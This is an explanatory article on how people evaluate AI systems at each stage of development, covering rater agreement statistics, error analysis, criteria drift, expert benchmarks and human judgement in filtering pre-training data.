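# Human evaluation at each stage of AI development, from prototype to monitoring after release

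## What counts as human evaluation, and what stages does an AI system go through?

Human evaluation of an AI system means people judging its data, outputs, behaviour or effects to inform a decision about the system. Examples include a contractor picking the better of two chatbot answers, a doctor checking whether a health app's advice could hurt somebody, and a product team reading complaints a month after launch. Most of these systems today are large language models, which learn to predict text from a very large collection of it and can then write answers, summaries or code on request.

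Developers use human evaluators because many of these outputs have no single right answer. A computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is correct, but nobody has a formula for judging whether a letter of condolence is tactful. In *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025) describe how a Google team tested an assistant for users of Fitbit fitness trackers. They treat human evaluation as the gold standard for outputs of this kind, but also call it expensive, slow and subjective. Those drawbacks are the main reason developers also use AI judges, which are language models that score outputs in place of people or alongside them.

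Researchers often define the term more narrowly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers test text-generating systems, defines human evaluation as evaluation that people produce while following a given guideline, and it covers only cases where people assess system-generated text. This definition suits a laboratory study, but it leaves out the user who presses a thumbs-down button without a guideline and the worker who judges a web page before any model has learned from it. Both judgements inform decisions about AI systems, so the wider definition is the useful one for following a system through its whole life. "Rater" keeps the narrower sense of a person who scores, labels or compares outputs under written instructions, while "evaluator" covers anyone whose judgement somebody uses.

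### Measuring a system and training it

Suppose a rater reads two answers to a question about back pain and prefers the shorter one. A developer can collect a thousand such preferences to measure whether a new version of the model beats the old one, then decide which to keep. Measuring in this way doesn't change the model.

The developer can also use the rater's preference to train the model, which changes what it writes later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training rewards the outputs that people prefer and penalises the ones they do not. In practice, most of the rewards usually come from a reward model trained to predict what raters would choose.

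A bad measurement misleads its readers, which a better measurement can correct, but a bad training signal changes the model itself. If raters favour confident answers whether or not they are true, training will produce more confident answers. A developer who then evaluates the model with the same raters and instructions will mistake the fault for progress, which is a good reason to keep some evaluators and questions out of training.

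The line between measuring a system and training it is not always sharp. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University said that evaluation measures what a system can do and also drives progress through repeated improvement. A list of failures is still a measurement when engineers read it to decide what to change, but it also becomes a training signal once they add corrected versions of those failures to the training data.

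### What form the judgement takes, and who gives it

A rater scores a single output on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). Teams can average scores and compare them from month to month, as long as raters keep meaning the same thing by a 4. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better, but this doesn't show whether both were bad. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications that use language models, notes that raters often agree more on comparisons than on scores because choosing is simpler.

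A yes/no label records whether an output has some property, such as containing dangerous advice. Winslow and colleagues prefer yes/no questions to rating scales where possible, again to improve agreement between raters. A written critique explains what is wrong with an output, which is what an engineer most needs to know, but critiques are hard to aggregate.

In an attempted attack, the evaluator tries to make the system produce something harmful. One success proves that a fault exists, but even a hundred failures are much weaker evidence that there is none, since the next attacker may be more skilful or more patient. To measure task performance, researchers have people carry out a task with the system's help and record how well they do. The participants' opinions of the model matter little to this measurement.

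The choice of evaluator matters as much as the form. Crowd workers do short paid tasks through an online platform. They are numerous and comparatively cheap, but their knowledge is general, so they may miss a medical error in a fluent answer. A domain expert, such as a doctor or a biologist, is more likely to catch the error but costs more and has less time. Staff members know the product and can answer within the hour, but they may judge it leniently because they want it released. Users know best whether an answer helped them, but most never report it, and those who do may not be representative.

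An outside assessor works for neither the developer nor the customer, and usually answers broader questions than a rater. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, recommends that an audit cover three questions that no rater could answer from a single output: whether the system is fit for purpose where people will use it, whether it performs as its maker claims, and whether the maker has reduced the risks far enough.

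Raters also need preparation. Winslow and colleagues wrote guidelines for their raters that contained the questions, definitions of the terms, and examples of ideal and inadequate answers. The raters practised on realistic tasks and received detailed feedback. Even with this preparation, raters' criteria frequently drift once the work begins, and a team that never checks for this may be comparing earlier and later ratings made to different standards.

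### Whether raters agree

A judgement that depends on which rater happened to give it is a weak basis for a decision. Teams therefore have more than one rater judge at least some of the same items and calculate inter-rater agreement, which is how often they give the same item the same judgement. The plain percentage can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

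kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items on which the raters would match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

For example, two raters might read the same 100 outputs, each call 10 of them unsafe, and agree on 84. By chance alone, both would say "unsafe" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the outputs and "safe" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%, only slightly below their actual agreement of 84%. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11.

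The figure is so low because the raters agreed mostly on outputs that neither flagged. Both flagged 2 outputs, neither flagged 82, and each flagged 8 that the other passed. They agreed on only 2 of the 18 outputs that at least one of them flagged, so a team would have learned very little about which outputs were unsafe. If each rater had called half the outputs unsafe, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

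Kappa is awkward to use as a pass mark because it depends on how common each label is. Published scales class 0.11 as "slight" agreement, but their bands are conventions not based on evidence. Some statisticians also think kappa understates agreement on rare categories, and unsafe outputs are usually rare. Reporting the raw counts alongside kappa helps. When there are more than two raters, or some have skipped items, researchers use related measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which Winslow and colleagues used.

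None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right. Two people without medical training can agree perfectly that a wrong dose looks fine. Low agreement may come from a vague guideline or careless work, both of which a team can fix. It may also come from raters who understand the question but hold different views, in which case a stricter guideline only hides their disagreement.

### The stages

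The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development by what engineers do: collecting and curating data, pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning, system integration, deployment and release, and monitoring and updates. Dividing it by what people have to judge gives a slightly different list. Prototypes come first, since somebody has to decide what to build. Data curation belongs with pre-training, and system integration with deployment. Safety testing before release becomes a separate stage, because judging whether a system is safe to release is unlike the judgments raters make during training.

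In research and prototyping, a team builds a rough version of an idea, sometimes just an existing model with new instructions, and people try it. Little is lost if the team discards the prototype, so it can reasonably decide whether to keep it based on a handful of opinions.

Pre-training is the first and largest training phase, in which a model learns to predict text. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. People mostly apply their judgement beforehand, when developers and data workers collect, clean and filter the text. Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but still needs work before it answers requests well.

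Fine-tuning follows pre-training and shapes the base model's behaviour with examples, ratings or other rewards. It needs far less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of human labour, which artificial training data is reducing. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can often supply the reward, so human raters matter most where no such check exists. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

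Safety testing before release is meant to find the harm a model could do. It includes red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail or cause harm so that its developers can find the faults before others do. It also includes uplift trials, which compare how well people do a risky task with and without the model's help.

Deployment puts the model to use inside a company or in public, usually as part of a larger system. Unlike GPT-5, which is a model, ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Raters who approved the model have therefore not yet judged the system people will use. Developers can release the system in steps or run an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one.

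Monitoring means measuring a system's behaviour and effects after people start using it. The evidence comes from complaints, ratings, incident reports and performance figures, and continues to arrive as long as the system runs.

| Stage | Who judges | Question put to them | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and prototyping | Staff, a few prospective users | Does this idea work well enough to build? | Which prototype to pursue |
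| Pre-training | Data workers, staff, domain experts | Is this text worth learning from? | What goes into the training data |
| Fine-tuning | Crowd workers, domain experts | Which answer is better? | What behaviour the training rewards |
| Safety testing before release | Red teamers, domain experts, outside assessors | Can the model cause serious harm, and do its safeguards hold? | Whether to release, restrict or delay |
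| Deployment | Staff of the organisation using it, early users | Does the whole system work for these tasks and these people? | Whether to extend, change or withdraw it |
| Monitoring | Users, staff reviewers, people the system affects | Does it still work, and what has gone wrong? | What to repair, and how urgently |

The stages don't always follow the order of the rows, because what a team learns from monitoring can change the next prototype and how it is tested. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, draws its own version of the AI lifecycle as a wheel, whose last phase, on real-world performance, includes collecting feedback, analysing errors and continuous improvement. Google, for example, offered its Fitbit assistant as an experiment from October 2024 to February 2025, and users who had opted in could ask it about their sleep, exercise and heart rate. The team tracked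 how people used it, noted the gaps and built an expanded version with new capabilities, which they tested internally on a broader set of criteria. They also updated their test questions to match real use.

How far back a team goes to fix a fault depends on the fault and the cost of repair. Fine-tuning a model again or connecting it to a database of recent facts can keep it current without repeating pre-training. A gap in the original training text is harder to fix this way. If the safety testers missed a harm, the team needs a new test as well as a new model.

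### Who should check whose work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out testing tasks for the whole AI lifecycle in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It groups these tasks as test, evaluation, verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose where people will use it.

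NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, an appendix to the framework, lists different tasks for testers at each stage. At the design stage, they check whether the assumptions behind the design, data collection and planned measurements fit the intended setting. During development, they validate and assess the model. At deployment, they test the system as part of a working process, including its users' experience and its compliance with legal and ethical requirements. In operation, they monitor the system, track incidents and errors, watch for unexpected properties, have subject experts help recalibrate the model, and maintain ways for people to seek redress.

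The appendix adds that the people who verify and validate a model should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it, and the framework also recommends separating them from the people who build and use it. Someone who wrote a test has already decided which failures to look for, and someone who built the model has reasons to hope that it passes. NIST's *Measure*, part of a companion playbook of suggested actions, proposes regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. It also suggests checking whether testers have the independence and resources to do the job.

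The word "ideally" gives organisations a lot of discretion. A company of six people may have nobody to spare for a separate evaluation team, and a separate team in a large company still has the same employer and launch date as the developers. The wording may also change, since NIST is revising the framework under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Separate evaluation can start before the product is finished. The playbook suggests that organisations test prototypes with their intended users early and change course when the results are poor.

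## What do people judge while a system is still a prototype?

A team with a prototype has to decide whether the idea works and which version of it to pursue. It also has to decide what will count as a good output. That standard tends to stay in use after the prototype, because the team will measure later versions against it.

Winslow and colleagues designed their Fitbit assistant for people who wanted to ask about their own data, look for healthier habits, or ask a general question about health. From these uses they worked out what the system had to get right, such as recognising which measurement a question concerned and over what period. Their earliest tests concentrated on safety and factual accuracy, which was sensible because a friendly tone doesn't help if the heart rate in the answer is wrong.

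Teams often think they have agreed on a standard when they haven't. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the system should handle an unusual case. Writing a test for the case forces them to choose. The guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tests taken from real failures, which people must find before they can write the tests.

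### Error analysis

Error analysis means reading a sample of outputs, noting what is wrong with each, and grouping the faults. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025), who teach a course on testing AI products, call it the most important activity in evaluation. They revised their procedure in September 2026.

The team first collects traces, which record what a user asked and what the system did in reply. If there are no users yet, a model can write realistic requests. Someone who knows the subject then reads at least 30 traces and writes free-form notes on the faults. Husain and Shankar advise initially noting only the first fault in each trace, because an early mistake often causes the others. For example, an assistant that misreads a date will look up the wrong week and then give advice about it, but only the misreading needs to be fixed.

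Next, the reader sorts the notes into groups and counts them. Each group that matters can become a criterion for later tests. For an imaginary assistant that answers tenants' questions about repairs, part of the result might look like this:

| Note on one trace | Group | Criterion for later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a plumber tomorrow, but there is no booking | Invented commitments | Mentions an appointment only if the booking system contains it |
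| Tenant smells gas, and the answer starts with a form | Missed emergencies | Puts the emergency number first when the message describes danger |
| Asks for the flat number a second time | Ignored information | Doesn't ask for anything the tenant has already given |

The counts help the team choose what to fix first, but severity matters too. One missed gas leak in 30 conversations is more urgent than nine repeated questions.

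The reader keeps going until new traces stop revealing new kinds of fault. Husain and Shankar suggest collecting about 100 varied traces and having an AI agent search the unread ones for likely examples of faults the reader has already described. A fault that affects one output in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 randomly chosen traces (1 − 0.9³⁰). A fault that affects one in a hundred has only a 26% chance, which rises to 63% with 100 traces. Error analysis is therefore good at finding common faults but poor at showing that rare ones are absent. Once an agent has searched for known faults, their counts also no longer indicate how often they occur in ordinary use.

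Handing the whole job to a model also risks hiding specific problems in broad categories. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), from the same series of guides, gives the example of users who keep complaining about "lag". A model might file their complaints under "performance issues", and the team would never notice that slow replies were a recurring problem. The guide recommends that a person annotate 30 to 50 traces before a model proposes any groups.

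A larger example is *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), a study of how well models answer questions about threats such as spyware. The researchers gave a short label to each fault in every answer that didn't meet all their criteria. They then merged similar labels and dropped those that didn't recur, which left 45 patterns. One was the lack of a warning that changing a device's settings might provoke the abuser. A general helpfulness score could easily hide this fault. Dropping one-off labels keeps the list manageable, but in a subject like this it could also discard a rare and dangerous fault. The researchers didn't require labellers to agree with one another, because they were looking for themes. A team comparing two versions of a system by their fault counts would need to check agreement first, using kappa or a similar statistic.

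### Why criteria change as people grade

Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write a rubric before looking at any data. Much of the evidence for this comes from an experiment in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Nine professionals who had built products with language models were asked to design automatic checks for a system that extracted up to three well-known names from a tweet and described each in a sentence. They graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen used the grades to choose between possible checks.

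Grading changed what the participants were looking for, an effect the researchers named criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants began by failing any output in which one of the extracted names was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Participants also disagreed about whether the system should leave Nike out altogether if a tweet contained "#Nike" or just remove the symbol. At least one decided only after grading several examples.

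The researchers describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They doubt that more time would have solved it, because the participants were adapting their standards to one system's behaviour, and a different model would behave differently. This is conjecture, since the participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool and nearly all of them worked on the same small task.

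Later papers have built on the finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for steering the scores that AI judges give, criticises earlier tools for making users state their criteria at the outset. *RubricCraft* (2026) names criteria drift as the closest precedent for its own work on checking rubrics. However, these papers cite the finding without repeating it, and other studies complicate it.

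Experts can write useful criteria before they see any output. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria people wrote before and after reading a model's answer. Specialists in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria that went well beyond the request, drawing on their training and on what they imagined the user would need. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team developing a chatbot with teaching experts. After the experts tried the chatbot, nobody made major structural changes to the criteria. People who have judged similar work for years may already have seen most of the faults.

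Evaluators do not necessarily get better with practice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds, but not clearly more accurate. They confused one criterion with another and tended to judge a chatbot's credibility by how many sources it cited, whether or not those sources were genuine or relevant.

A rubric that a team finalizes before reading any outputs will probably leave something out. But scores given under different rubrics can't be compared fairly, so a workable compromise is to draft the rubric, grade a sample with it, revise it, and then freeze a numbered version for each comparison. If the rubric changes later, raters need to regrade the old outputs.

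The team should also ask why it wants to change a requirement. Adding a rule about emergency numbers after discovering a missed gas leak corrects an oversight. Relaxing "every name" to "most names" because the system can't manage every name may just lower the standard. Legal and safety requirements shouldn't depend on how well the prototype performs.

### What a pilot comparison can settle

Suppose the team fixes the commonest faults and calls the result version B. Raters compare it with version A on 100 different requests, without knowing which is which, and prefer B on 58 of them. An approximate 95% interval for the share of all such requests on which raters would prefer B is:

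0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 0.58 ± 0.097

The interval runs from about 48% to 68%. If the team repeated the pilot many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true share. Since 50% lies inside the interval, the pilot doesn't settle whether raters prefer B. If the two versions were equally good, B would still get 58 or more wins about 7% of the time.

To get an interval of ±5 points, the team needs about 385 comparisons:

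1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

The formula uses 0.5 because an even split gives the widest interval, so 385 is enough whatever the result. If B still won 58% of the 385, the interval would run from about 53% to 63%, and the team could say with some confidence that raters prefer B.

These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent. Ten raters judging the same ten requests also produce 100 comparisons, but these provide much less information about requests in general than comparisons on 100 different requests would. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will win by chance. If a team tests ten new versions in separate pilots and none is better than the old one, there is still about an even chance that at least one will win 58 or more of its 100 comparisons. The team should retest the winner on new requests before trusting its score.

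Small samples are enough when the difference is large. Anthropic's guide recommends 20 to 50 tests because early changes to a system often have obvious effects. If B won 40 comparisons out of 50, the interval for B's win rate would run from about 69% to 91%, and more rating would waste money. If B won only 58 out of 100, a team that had to choose today and would pay the same for either version should still choose B, but it shouldn't announce that B is better.

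A single preference figure can also hide what people like and dislike. Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, had 82 current and former postgraduates work with four models on research tasks in their own fields. In each of 604 sessions, an evaluator spent up to 20 minutes with a model, then scored it from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same overall average, at 4.09 and 4.08, but Gemini-2.5 scored highest of the four for accurate analysis and lowest for saving the user time and effort. A developer could act on that difference, which isn't visible in the overall averages. The researchers excluded raters whose rankings correlated poorly with everyone else's, which removes careless raters but can also remove people who wanted something different from the model.

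### How experts build tests for later stages

Some tests stay useful long after the prototype is gone. Experts build them by writing tasks, deciding how to grade the answers, and measuring how well people do on the same tasks.

According to Anthropic's guide, a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. The guide also recommends writing a reference solution to prove that the task can be passed, and including cases where the system should not do the behavior being tested. A team that tests only whether a model searches the web when it should may end up with a model that searches for everything.

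Grading mistakes can obscure what a team wants to measure. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other problems, that the grading rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model with fewer constraints, the score rose to 95%.

For open-ended work, experts can write a rubric or compare whole pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses comparison. The team recruited professionals from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, with an average of 14 years' experience. These professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished piece of work for each. A typical task would take a professional seven hours. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions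 in between.

Other experts from the same occupation then graded a subset of 220 tasks. They saw the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, ranked them, and explained their choice. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model, so grading a model probably took about 2,000 hours of expert time, or less where an expert ranked several models' work in one sitting.

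Claude Opus 4.1, then the best of the seven models tested, equalled or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%, and Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly further from parity than the 2.4-point gap to 50%. Several newer models have since passed 50%, with the best at roughly 74%.

The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so personal taste could have affected many of the grades. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The tasks came with all the context a worker would need, whereas most jobs involve finding out what the client wants.

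The experts' written reasons also served as notes for error analysis. The team grouped the reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, so they gave it instructions to check its files more carefully. The instructions eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

GDPval uses the professionals' own work as its human baseline, a measure of how well people do on the same test. Without a human baseline, a score is hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers to medical questions against criteria that doctors wrote. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports that it scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinical work, against 60.9% for Claude Fable 5. These figures rank the two models, but they don't show whether 63.4% is better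 than a doctor would score.

OpenAI did collect a baseline for that test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's finding that an earlier model, GPT-5.4, beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. Those conditions make the result more impressive than a win over doctors working from memory. Still, a doctor who is used to giving short answers could lose points for completeness without giving worse care. Anyone who reports a baseline should therefore say how many people took part, how they were chosen, how much time and which tools they had, and whether they knew how the answers would be scored.

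How people compare with a model also depends on whether they have a model's help, and the comparison can change quickly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors working alone scored lowest on the original HealthBench in tests from September 2024, while doctors who edited a model's answer could improve it. By April 2025, newer models on their own were outscoring the doctors.

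Some later versions of a test drop the human baseline. *GDPval-AA v2.1*, a ranking by the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857. These are Elo ratings, which are based on contests between competitors, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. The ratings don't show how either model compares with a professional.

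### How often researchers use human evaluation

Many researchers never ask people to judge the outputs of a new method. Yang and colleagues used language models to read 14,171 papers published at four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They analysed 3,334 that dealt with tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarising. The share that reported human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share that used AI judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

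Human evaluation was much more common for some tasks than others. Only 26% of translation papers used it, and after adjusting for other factors, papers on translation or question answering were about half as likely to use it as papers on other tasks. Overall, papers with an AI judge were 28% more likely to report human evaluation than papers without one. In question answering, though, human evaluation dropped steeply as AI judging spread.

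The counts are probably accurate enough to show the trend. In a sample of 110 papers, the models' answers matched human readers' answers 90% of the time on whether a paper included human evaluation. Most of the mismatches were papers that the models wrongly counted as including it, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

Researchers also describe what they measured in inconsistent ways. Yang and colleagues found 7,418 differently worded criteria, which they sorted into just over a hundred standard ones. Some of the wordings differ only in capitalization, but others differ in meaning. For example, they put "factuality" and "factual consistency" in the same category, although a summary can be consistent with its source and still be false if the source is wrong. Unless a paper includes the question its raters answered, a reader may not know which of the two they judged. Yang and colleagues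 cite earlier reviews that also found human evaluation methods inconsistent and called for standard guidelines.

The most common criteria have changed as models have improved. Dialogue researchers now ask about fluency much less than they used to, probably because modern models rarely fail at it. Summarisation researchers increasingly ask whether the summary is true and whether it leaves anything out.

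## Can people tell which text a model should learn from?

Nobody can read a whole pre-training collection. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compares ways of choosing training text, uses a collection of 200 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Reading one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about 1.7 million years to finish it.

People read small samples, label examples to train an automatic filter, and set rules about sources, such as always including Wikipedia. Their judgements help a developer decide which sources to keep, which documents to let through, and what dangerous or illegal material to remove.

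### Auditing a source

In an audit, people read a random sample from a source, and the developer uses the share of bad text to decide whether to keep the source, clean it or drop it. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited 205 collections from five public multilingual datasets. They recruited 51 volunteers who together were proficient in about 70 languages. For each collection, a volunteer read up to 100 lines and marked each line as usable, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In collections that paired sentences with translations, volunteers also marked wrong translations.

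In 87 of the collections, less than half the text was usable, and in 15 the volunteers found no usable lines. Much of one dataset's "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. Overall averages hid these failures because the text in the largest languages was mostly good. In the same dataset, 93% of lines were correct when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when they were weighted equally.

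A sample of 100 lines is enough to reject a worthless source. If none of the lines are usable, the usable share of the whole source is very probably below 3%. But if half are usable, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to reliably rank two middling sources.

The volunteers didn't always speak the language they were checking. Non-speakers evidently found it easier to spot junk than to check a translation. They gave the same label as proficient speakers 98% of the time on a dataset of single-language text, but only 79% of the time on one of translated pairs, even when the only options were correct and incorrect.

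Kreutzer and colleagues also compared their results with the quality of a translation model trained on similar data. Across 21 languages, translation quality had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct lines and 0.66 with the amount of data. The correlation was highest, at 0.73, with the estimated number of good sentences, which combines the two. Discarding half of a small collection to clean it may therefore make a model worse overall.

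More recent audits have helped developers choose sources. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), researchers compared four groups of web crawls to decide which crawls to use in their next release. They read 50 documents from each group in each of 22 languages. Documents from the newer Common Crawl group were about half as likely to read unnaturally as those from the other three.

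In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had native or fluent speakers check an average of 348 documents from that next release in each of 23 languages. Most of the "Bosnian" text turned out to be Serbian. However, one Czech rater called 34% of the text unnatural and another only 1%, so a rule that dropped any source with more than 10% unnatural text would have given opposite results for the two raters.

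### Labelling documents to train a filter

To build a filter, developers collect labels for a sample of documents, train a small model called a classifier to predict those labels, and run it over the whole collection. They then keep the documents with the highest scores. Developers once got the labels from people, or from sources that people had chosen as examples of good writing, but now they often get them from a language model.

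To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used set of educational web pages, researchers had Meta's Llama-3-70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. They then trained a small classifier to predict these scores and used it to filter 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) down to 1.3 trillion. Having a large model score every page would cost far more. *LittleLearner* (2026) puts the cost of labelling just the finished FineWeb-Edu at about $46 million, even at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash.

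People still write the criteria and check the model that does the labelling. For *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025), 15 people scored 511 documents for educational value, with three scores for each document. In a pilot without training, some raters misunderstood the task despite written guidelines. After training, a majority agreed on the score for 78.5% of the documents. The researchers used these scores to choose three language models, which then labelled over 14 million documents in 35 languages.

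A small check can still reveal a problem. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked master's students to score 100 web pages using the FineWeb-Edu criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

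They also had a model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. About 6% of the pages (7% according to the paper's abstract) failed the FineWeb-Edu filter before the rewrite and passed it afterwards. A spammer could exploit this, since the filter may classify an advertisement as educational if it is written like an encyclopaedia entry.

### Do people's ratings lead to a better model?

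In *DataComp-LM*, 16 AI graduate students and professors marked 499 web pages as good or bad for training, to test whether text that careful readers rate highly produces a better model. Their instructions included a list of the tests the model would be given. Three people judged each page, and all three agreed on 281 of them. Average agreement between raters was 71%. On a yes/no question, raters who use the labels in the same proportions will agree at least half the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was at most about 0.42.

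The researchers then used several automatic filters to select training text from the same pool, keeping about 15% of it each time, and trained a model with a billion parameters on each selection. They compared two numbers for each filter:

- **Match with the raters.** This is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would give 50%.
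- **Quality of the trained model.** This is an average over 22 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

The filter that best matched the raters used a language model to judge whether each page would be useful. It reached 82% on the first measure, but the model trained on its selection scored about 28.5. Simple classifiers based on word patterns reached about 73%, and several led to models that scored above 31. Across all the filters, the researchers found no clear relationship between how well a filter agreed with the raters and how well the resulting model performed.

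Human ratings could still have some value. In a related comparison, the filter that prompted a language model scored 28.6, slightly better than the 27.5 with no quality filter. No one trained a model on pages that people had picked, because 499 pages are far too few. The researchers suspect that people would choose too narrow a range of text. Raters see one page at a time, but a page's value depends on what else is in the collection. A clear introduction to photosynthesis adds little if the collection already has a thousand of them.

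Rules about good sources can fail too. Adding Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to C4, an older web dataset, raised the trained model's score by 2.2 points, but adding them to the project's best filtered text lowered the score by 1.2 points.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, offer an explanation. Many filters learn to tell a trusted set of documents from ordinary web text, which in effect ranks each page by this ratio:

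probability of the page in the trusted set / probability of the page in ordinary web text

A filter can rank a page highly because it is unlike the ordinary web, even if it isn't typical of the trusted set. In experiments, stricter filtering generally improved test scores but often made models worse at predicting the trusted text. Training on filtered web pages could beat training on the trusted set. The filter was mostly removing noise, so finding more text of the kind people admire may be the wrong goal.

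In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether developers will need filters at all. They trained models of different sizes on a sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models that were large enough and trained for long enough did best on the unfiltered text. Some benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

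This result doesn't yet justify abandoning filters. The researchers project that one standard filter would stop helping on the full collection of 240 trillion tokens when training uses about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest pre-training runs. Filtering still helps when training uses less computation. In *FLUX* (2026), a model trained on barely filtered text scored 2.6 points below one trained on a standard filtered set. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that a filter based on AI quality scores beat random selection on eight tests. Filtering seems mainly to save computing power, and it becomes less useful as developers have more of it.

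Developers therefore need to test a filter by training on what it selects, though reading documents is still a useful first check. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers read the 25 highest-ranked and 25 lowest-ranked documents to see what each classifier favoured, then trained a one-billion-parameter model to see whether the selection helped.

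### Whose writing counts as good?

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) points out that "high-quality" has no clear definition for pre-training text. Critics object that, without one, developers choose writing by people like themselves. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that a widely used filter favours text by a narrow and powerful part of society.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. They compared how the filters treated web texts that a classifier had identified as African American Language and texts in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, only about 0.0009% of documents were in African American Language.

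One reply is that filters also remove caricatures. Three native speakers rated texts from C4 and from a version made without its blocklist of banned words, and found more stereotyped and inappropriate texts in the version without the blocklist. Even in C4, they thought 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by native speakers, and some were company marketing. The choice of sources may also matter more than the filter. Most filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations than song lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are rare online.

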